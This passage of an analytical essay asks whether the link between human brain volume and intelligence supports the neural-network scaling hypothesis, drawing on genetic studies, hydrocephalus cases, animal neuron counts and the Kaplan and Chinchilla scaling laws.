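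General growth seems a less likely explanation for the link between head size and intelligence. In *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length*, genetic variants for a larger head in infancy were associated with higher intelligence scores, while variants for a heavier or longer baby were not. If the head-size variants affected intelligence by improving growth throughout the body, the variants for weight and length should have shown a similar association.

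The sibling and genetic estimates range from 1.5 to 2.7 IQ points per SD of brain size, compared with the 3.6 points implied by the raw correlation of 0.24. Genes with separate effects on both traits could inflate all of these estimates. Lee and Morris still call the link "probably causal", but they suspect that overall size is a proxy for something else, possibly the number of neurons in certain critical regions. The best reading of the evidence so far agrees with theirs: something closely tied to brain size probably raises intelligence by a small amount, but it may not be size itself.

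### Men, women and abnormally large brains

The University of Vienna press release about the 2015 meta-analysis gives two reasons to doubt that brain size matters much. One is that men have larger brains than women on average, but no higher overall IQ. Men's brains are about a tenth larger, or roughly one SD, so at 2.7 IQ points per SD of brain size, men would be expected to score nearly 3 points higher.

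Test makers have tended to balance their tests so that neither sex has an advantage, which makes equal overall scores weaker evidence than they seem. Men are also taller, and height correlated with brain volume at 0.55 in the UK Biobank data that Jansen and colleagues used, so some of men's extra brain tissue may go with a bigger body and add nothing to reasoning. But height can't explain the correlation between brain size and intelligence, which hardly fell when Nave's team controlled for it. Most studies also adjust for sex, which in effect compares men with men and women with women. Without that adjustment the correlation would tend to look weaker, because the sexes differ in average brain size without a matching difference in test scores.

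It is less clear whether brain size matters equally in both sexes. *Sexual dimorphism in the relationship between brain complexity, volume and general intelligence* found that brain volume correlated with g among women in every group, but the correlation among men was not statistically significant in two of them. However, the 2015 meta-analysis found about the same association in both sexes.

If the average man and woman are equally intelligent, their brains must differ in some way that makes up for the difference in size. That is compatible with brain size having a small causal effect on intelligence, but less compatible with the assumption that all human brains share one design. The sex difference is therefore a better argument against the claim that intelligence is mostly a matter of brain size than against the claim that size has a small effect.

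The university's other example is megalencephaly, a condition in which the brain grows abnormally large. People who have it typically score below average, so more brain tissue isn't always better, which few people dispute. The mutations responsible disturb the way cells grow and divide, so they can damage the brain's organisation while enlarging it. Of the 343 genes that Jansen and colleagues linked to brain volume, 89 can cause inherited disorders when a single mutation disrupts them, including *AKT3*, which is linked to megalencephaly, and *CDK6*, which is linked to abnormally small heads. The effects of a drastic mutation in such a gene are a poor guide to what its common, mild variants do in healthy people. For the same reason, the low scores of people born with abnormally small brains can't establish that size matters within the normal range.

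### Hydrocephalus

A more dramatic objection comes from hydrocephalus, in which fluid builds up inside the skull and compresses the brain. In 1980 the journalist Roger Lewin reported in *Science* on a patient of the British doctor John Lorber, a mathematics student with an IQ of 126 who supposedly had "virtually no brain". If someone could earn a mathematics degree with 5% of a normal brain, brain size could hardly matter to intelligence.

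In *Hydrocephalus and Intelligence*, Gwern Branwen examines the three reports that advocates of this view rely on. Lorber never published the student's scans or said which IQ test he took. A 2012 paper by Oliveira and colleagues contained brain images copied from elsewhere, and the journal retracted it. In 2007, Feuillet and colleagues described a French civil servant who was married with children, but his IQ was 75, so his case does not show normal intelligence.

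Branwen also draws on the anthropologist John Hawks, who doubted Lorber's measurements. Lorber claimed that the cortex was only a millimetre thick, which brain scanners of the 1970s could not reliably show. He also said that half of his most severe cases had IQs above 100. Half of all healthy people do too, so the claim would mean that losing most of the brain would not lower IQ on average. Lorber was also looking for remarkable cases, so the ones he found were likely to be unrepresentative.

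Even a genuine scan would not show clearly how much of the brain had been lost, because fluid can squeeze the same neurons into less space. Branwen predicts that closer study of high-functioning patients would find far less loss of neurons than the scans suggest. This is plausible, but few such patients have had detailed scans or post-mortems. Outcomes are worse where tissue is certainly missing. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half the brain to treat severe epilepsy, and in one follow-up that Branwen cites, only 5 of the 24 patients over 18 had paid work. However, epilepsy had often damaged these patients' brains before the operation, so the surgery does not fully explain their outcomes.

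Branwen argues more broadly that the hydrocephalus claims conflict with everything else known about brains. Brain tissue uses a great deal of energy, so evolution should have removed any large part that did nothing. Branwen cites studies by Nave's, Cox's and Lee's teams as evidence that neuron count and brain volume correlate with intelligence and contribute to it. Only Lee's study supports the causal claim, and none of the three counted neurons.

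Branwen explains why some patients cope well by comparing brains to artificial networks. Engineers can often remove much of a trained network with only a slight loss of performance, yet a network that starts at the reduced size usually does not learn as well. A brain could likewise need its full size to learn but tolerate much damage afterward. The analogy shows how both could be true, but it is not evidence about patients.

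A well-documented patient with little brain tissue and a high IQ would be important for neurology because the case would show that a brain can tolerate a large loss, especially a gradual one. But we would still not know what that person would have scored without the disease, which is the relevant comparison for the correlation among healthy people.

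## Whether brain volume is like network size

Even if extra brain tissue raises intelligence a little, this supports the scaling hypothesis only if artificial networks benefit from size in a similar way. We can check this roughly by comparing the two effects.

For people, a correlation of 0.24 works out at about 3.6 more IQ points for every 9.5% (one SD) of extra brain volume. For networks, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a scaling law in 2020 in which a language model's error, L, falls as its number of parameters, N, grows:

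L ∝ N^(-0.076)

The law applies when the model has plenty of data and trains for long enough to use it.

| Increase in size | IQ points, if r = 0.24 | Fall in a network's error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% larger | 3.8 | 0.7% |
| 50% larger | 16 | 3% |
| Twice as large | 27 | 5% |
| Three times as large | 44 | 8% |

Like Shulman's estimate for a doubled brain, the IQ figures treat the whole correlation as causal. They also assume that each 9.5% increase in brain volume adds 3.6 points. With the sibling and genetic estimates of 1.5 to 2.7 points per SD, a doubling would add only 11 to 21 points. If each extra cubic centimetre adds the same number of points, rather than each extra percentage, a doubling would add 38 points instead of 27. Human brains vary too little in size to show which assumption is right.

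IQ and a network's error have no common unit. IQ ranks people against one another, so someone who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70. A network's error measures how badly it predicts its data, regardless of how other networks perform.

A correlation also doesn't measure a scaling exponent, because it depends on how much everything else varies. If a thousand networks differed in size as much as human brains do, and in nothing else, size would correlate almost perfectly with performance, even though a network one SD larger than average would have an error only 0.7% lower. If the networks also differed in their data and training, enough to matter four times as much as size, the correlation would drop to about 0.24, but the exponent would still be 0.076. The correlation would rise again if the networks varied more in size. A correlation of 0.24 is therefore compatible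 with a steep or a very shallow scaling law.

### Large differences between people with similar brains

The narrow range of human brain sizes is hard to reconcile with the wide range of human ability. Among the middle 95% of people by brain size, the largest brain is about 1.5 times the size of the smallest. Under Kaplan's law, the same difference in network size would change a network's error by only 3%.

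Perhaps a small fall in error brings a large gain in ability. A network learns the common patterns in its data first, and the last small reductions in error come from learning rare and subtle patterns, such as those needed to follow a long argument. IQ tests may also make people look more different than they are, because they leave out questions that everyone or nobody can answer, which don't help to rank people. A test that included recognising faces and walking across a room would show much smaller differences.

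Both ideas help explain why people seem to differ so much, but neither explains why so little of the difference is associated with brain volume. A scale that magnifies small differences magnifies those due to brain size along with all the others, so the share due to size stays roughly the same.

Most of the difference must therefore come from something else. Harmful mutations might make signals between neurons noisier, which would hurt long chains of reasoning most. A person who gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake 82% of the time. At 97% per step, that falls to 54%. Noise would also fit the finding that people with higher IQs tend to react faster, because a noisy brain takes longer to identify what it sees. Brains may also differ in how readily their synapses change, much as networks differ in learning rate, the size of the adjustments they make during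 training. And a child who enjoys numbers and thinks about them all day is, in effect, training on different data. Entirely different brain designs seem less likely, because they should produce distinct groups, whereas IQ varies smoothly, as it would if many genes each had a small effect.

A proponent of scaling can use all this to explain the weak correlation. An engineer can train one network design at ten sizes and change nothing else, but no one can do that with people. Comparing people is more like comparing networks that had slightly different settings and ran on chips of uneven quality, some of them faulty. The effect of size would be hard to see in such a group, and easier to see between species averages, where individual differences cancel out.

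This is a good reply, but it drops the assumption that a large brain differs from a small one mainly in how much tissue it has, which helped make the human evidence attractive. It also makes the argument depend more on comparisons between species, whose brains differ in more than size.

### Brains with capacity to spare

Gwern Branwen has since proposed a different reason for the weak correlation in the essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024). Branwen accepts that brain volume has a real, causal effect on intelligence but finds it "surprisingly small", even for such a crude measure of capacity. Chimpanzees also seem to rival some humans in ingenuity, with brains less than a third the size of ours. GPT-3 has about 0.1 trillion parameters, while a very loose estimate for the human brain is 100 trillion, each of which may be worth thousands of artificial ones. At face value, that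 makes GPT-3 less than a hundred-thousandth the size of a brain. Branwen finds it more plausible that GPT-3 knows or does about a thousandth as much as a brain, which would mean that brains use their capacity very wastefully.

Branwen suggests that human brains are heavily overparameterized, meaning that they have far more capacity than they need to fit the data they receive. This sounds wasteful, because a model with too much capacity can simply memorise its examples. Branwen argues that with the right training the extra capacity helps a brain find general rules, and the main evidence is a phenomenon called grokking:

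1. Researchers train a small network on arithmetic problems. It soon memorises the answers but fails on new problems.
2. They keep training it, while a penalty on large parameter values makes memorised answers costly to keep.
3. After a long period with little visible progress, the network begins to solve new problems too. It has replaced its memorised answers with a general method.

Branwen thinks a very high learning rate could "catapult" a large network out of its memorised solution, and that a lower rate could then let it settle into a better one. Repeating the cycle would produce something like the stages of childhood. The network has to be very large because extra parameters provide smooth routes between solutions.

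The theory would explain why people forget most of what they read, and nearly all of early childhood, but cope well with unfamiliar problems. It would also explain why language models memorise whole pages but make odd mistakes. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* also discusses savants, such as Kim Peek, who memorised books as a small child but could not explain many common proverbs. Branwen thinks their brains have stayed closer to memorising. Most savants have other neurological problems, though, so their difficulty with abstraction may be unrelated to their memories.

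Branwen's full test would be to train a network of more than 10 trillion parameters, possibly over 100 trillion, on only about 100 million words. A smaller test would be to train small models on arithmetic and check whether catapulting makes their error on the hardest problems fall more steeply. Branwen rates the whole idea "unlikely".

The correlation may not need this explanation. Under Kaplan's law, 10% more parameters lowers a network's error by less than 1%, so an ordinary scaling law would also predict a small effect from a small difference in size. The theory also implies that a brain with spare capacity should gain little from having 10% more, but Branwen holds that larger networks learn more from each example, which should make size more valuable. We can't say how large a correlation the theory predicts without knowing which effect is stronger.

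Critics have concentrated on the amount of data that people need. DeepMind's "Chinchilla" scaling law of 2022 gives a network's error as

L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

where D is the amount of training data, E is the error that no network can avoid, and A and B are constants. When a developer divides a budget sensibly between a larger network and more data, the two fractions come out roughly equal. An infinitely large network would make the first fraction zero, so the second could double without raising the total error. With an exponent of about 0.3, doubling it means using 2^(1/0.3), or about ten, times less data. People seem to learn from thousands to millions of times less data than language models, so under this law even unlimited size would close only a small part of the gap.

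The Chinchilla law describes networks trained in the usual way, to save computation, and it may not hold under very different training. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* points to newer work that gets more out of small datasets with larger models, heavier penalties on memorising, and many passes through the same text. So the objection doesn't refute Branwen's proposal, but it does count against using the brain as a simple argument for size, because an unusual way of training is supposed to be what makes the brain's size so useful.

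People could also need less data than networks partly because evolution gave the brain a better design. The human genome has about three billion letters, far too few to specify trillions of connections one by one, but it could give a baby's brain a good starting structure and a preference for attending to useful things.

### Volume, neurons and synapses

A network's size is the number of parameters it has, whereas brain volume includes neurons, their fibres, supporting cells and blood vessels. Brain volume could still be a good measure of network size if larger brains had proportionately more neurons or synapses.

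In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel reviews cell counts from the brains of more than 30 species. Her laboratory breaks brain tissue down into a liquid suspension of cell nuclei and counts the nuclei in a sample. By this method, a human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a similar number of other cells. The method destroys the tissue, so researchers can't use it on living people who take intelligence tests.

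Two people could also have the same brain volume but rather different numbers of neurons, because neurons are not spread evenly through the brain. The cerebral cortex makes up about 82% of the human brain but holds only 20 to 25% of its neurons. Most of the rest are in the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement and works with the cortex in thought.

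Across primate species, brain volume predicts neuron count well. A primate brain with ten times as many neurons is ten or eleven times larger, and the human brain fits this pattern, which is why Herculano-Houzel describes it as a scaled-up primate brain. This is the best biological support for the idea that evolution made humans more intelligent largely by adding neurons to the same design. But the design changes slightly with size even among primates, because a smaller fraction of neurons send fibres to distant regions in a larger cortex.

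Outside the primates, brain size is not proportional to the number of neurons. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 35 times larger, because its neurons are also bigger. Cows and chimpanzees both have brains of about 400 grams, yet their abilities are very different. Scott Alexander's article on Slate Star Codex gives densities of about 7,000 neurons per milligram of brain tissue for elephants, 25,000 for humans and up to 200,000 for birds. A crow can therefore have as many neurons as a fairly large monkey. Elephants have about a third as many cortical neurons as humans, which helps answer Yudkowsky's question of why their huge brains have not made them more intelligent than us.

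Herculano-Houzel also reports that gorillas outperform capuchin monkeys on mental tests, although capuchins have much larger brains for their body size. This is evidence against Branwen's 2021 suggestion that flexible behaviour depends on the neurons "left over" from running the body, and for the view that it depends on the total number of neurons.

Long-finned pilot whales are an apparent exception to the link between neuron count and intelligence. They may have about 37 billion cortical neurons, more than twice as many as humans. However, their neurons are further apart and their fibres carry signals more slowly, which may cancel the advantage. Researchers also know little about how intelligent pilot whales are, so the case shows at most that neuron count does not determine intelligence by itself.

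People usually compare parameters with synapses, not neurons. The limited evidence that Herculano-Houzel cites suggests that synapse density is about the same across species. If so, the number of synapses rises with brain volume, and volume is a better measure of "parameters" than it first appears. But a cow would then have about as many parameters as a chimpanzee, and a crow would have very few. Synapse count, the closest biological match to network size, would therefore be a worse guide to intelligence than neuron count. Someone could keep the analogy by counting neurons instead, but they would be doing so to fit the animal data, not because anything about artificial networks requires it.

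### Shrinking brains

Human brains appear to have become smaller since the end of the last ice age. *Selection for smaller brains in Holocene human evolution* (Hawks, 2011) compared skulls from Europe, China, southern Africa and Australia and found that the space inside them had shrunk by 100 to 150 millilitres in 10,000 years. Among European men, the average fell from 1,496 ml in the Neolithic to 1,391 ml in modern times.

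Smaller bodies don't explain the change. Hawks used the link between body weight and brain size in living people to calculate that losing a kilogram should reduce the skull's volume by 4.3 ml. People became at most 5 kg lighter, which accounts for about 22 ml. A loss of 150 ml would have required them to become 34 kg lighter. In Europe, skulls kept shrinking for several thousand years while average height barely changed.

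The evidence for this loss of brain volume has gaps. Researchers measured the skulls in different ways, some of the oldest samples are small, and a series from ancient Nubia shows no steady decline. The overall loss would still be about one SD. At 3.6 IQ points per SD, that loss would predict a fall of 3 to 5 IQ points, or 1 to 4 points using the sibling and genetic estimates.

There are no IQ scores from the Neolithic, so such a fall in IQ could have happened undetected. It could also have been offset by other changes. Hawks suggests that smaller brains may have been an advantage when early farmers ate poorly, and notes that a more compact brain has shorter connections. The shrinkage is therefore compatible with brain size having a small effect on intelligence, but it fits badly with the view that intelligence is mostly a matter of size. Over the same period, people developed cities, writing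 and science with somewhat smaller brains than their ancestors had.

### Training time and culture

The obvious explanation for those achievements is that people had more to learn from, and artificial networks also do better with more to learn from. Training computation is roughly the computation per step multiplied by the number of steps, so a small network trained for a long time can outperform a large one trained briefly. A similar calculation for animals multiplies the brain's operations per second by the time it spends learning. Very rough estimates, each uncertain by about a factor of ten, give 2 × 10^21 operations for a cat, 2 × 10^22 for a raven and 10^25 for a human. Training GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 operations.

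This ordering puts ravens above cats, although ravens have smaller brains. It also fits Branwen's observation in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that intelligent animals, including primates, elephants, whales and some birds, tend to have long childhoods and long lives. But the ordering is weak evidence for the formula, because only a handful of animals have estimates and people rank their intelligence by impression. Large brains and long childhoods also usually evolved together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

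Culture also complicates the comparison. A chimpanzee learns mostly from its own life and the animals around it, while a person can learn through language from millions of people, many of them long dead. Once our ancestors could pass on skills reliably, each generation started with more knowledge than the last, and small improvements in the brain became more useful because there was more to learn. This could allow a modest difference in brain size to lead to a very large difference in what a species achieves.

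All of this is consistent with the scaling hypothesis, but it is harder to reconcile with the argument from brain volume. Humans differ from chimpanzees in brain size, length of childhood and access to culture, and a comparison of brain size alone attributes the effects of all three to size. Comparisons between living people partly avoid this problem, since nearly everyone grows up over a similar number of years and learns a language, but people's brains differ in size by only a few tens of per cent.
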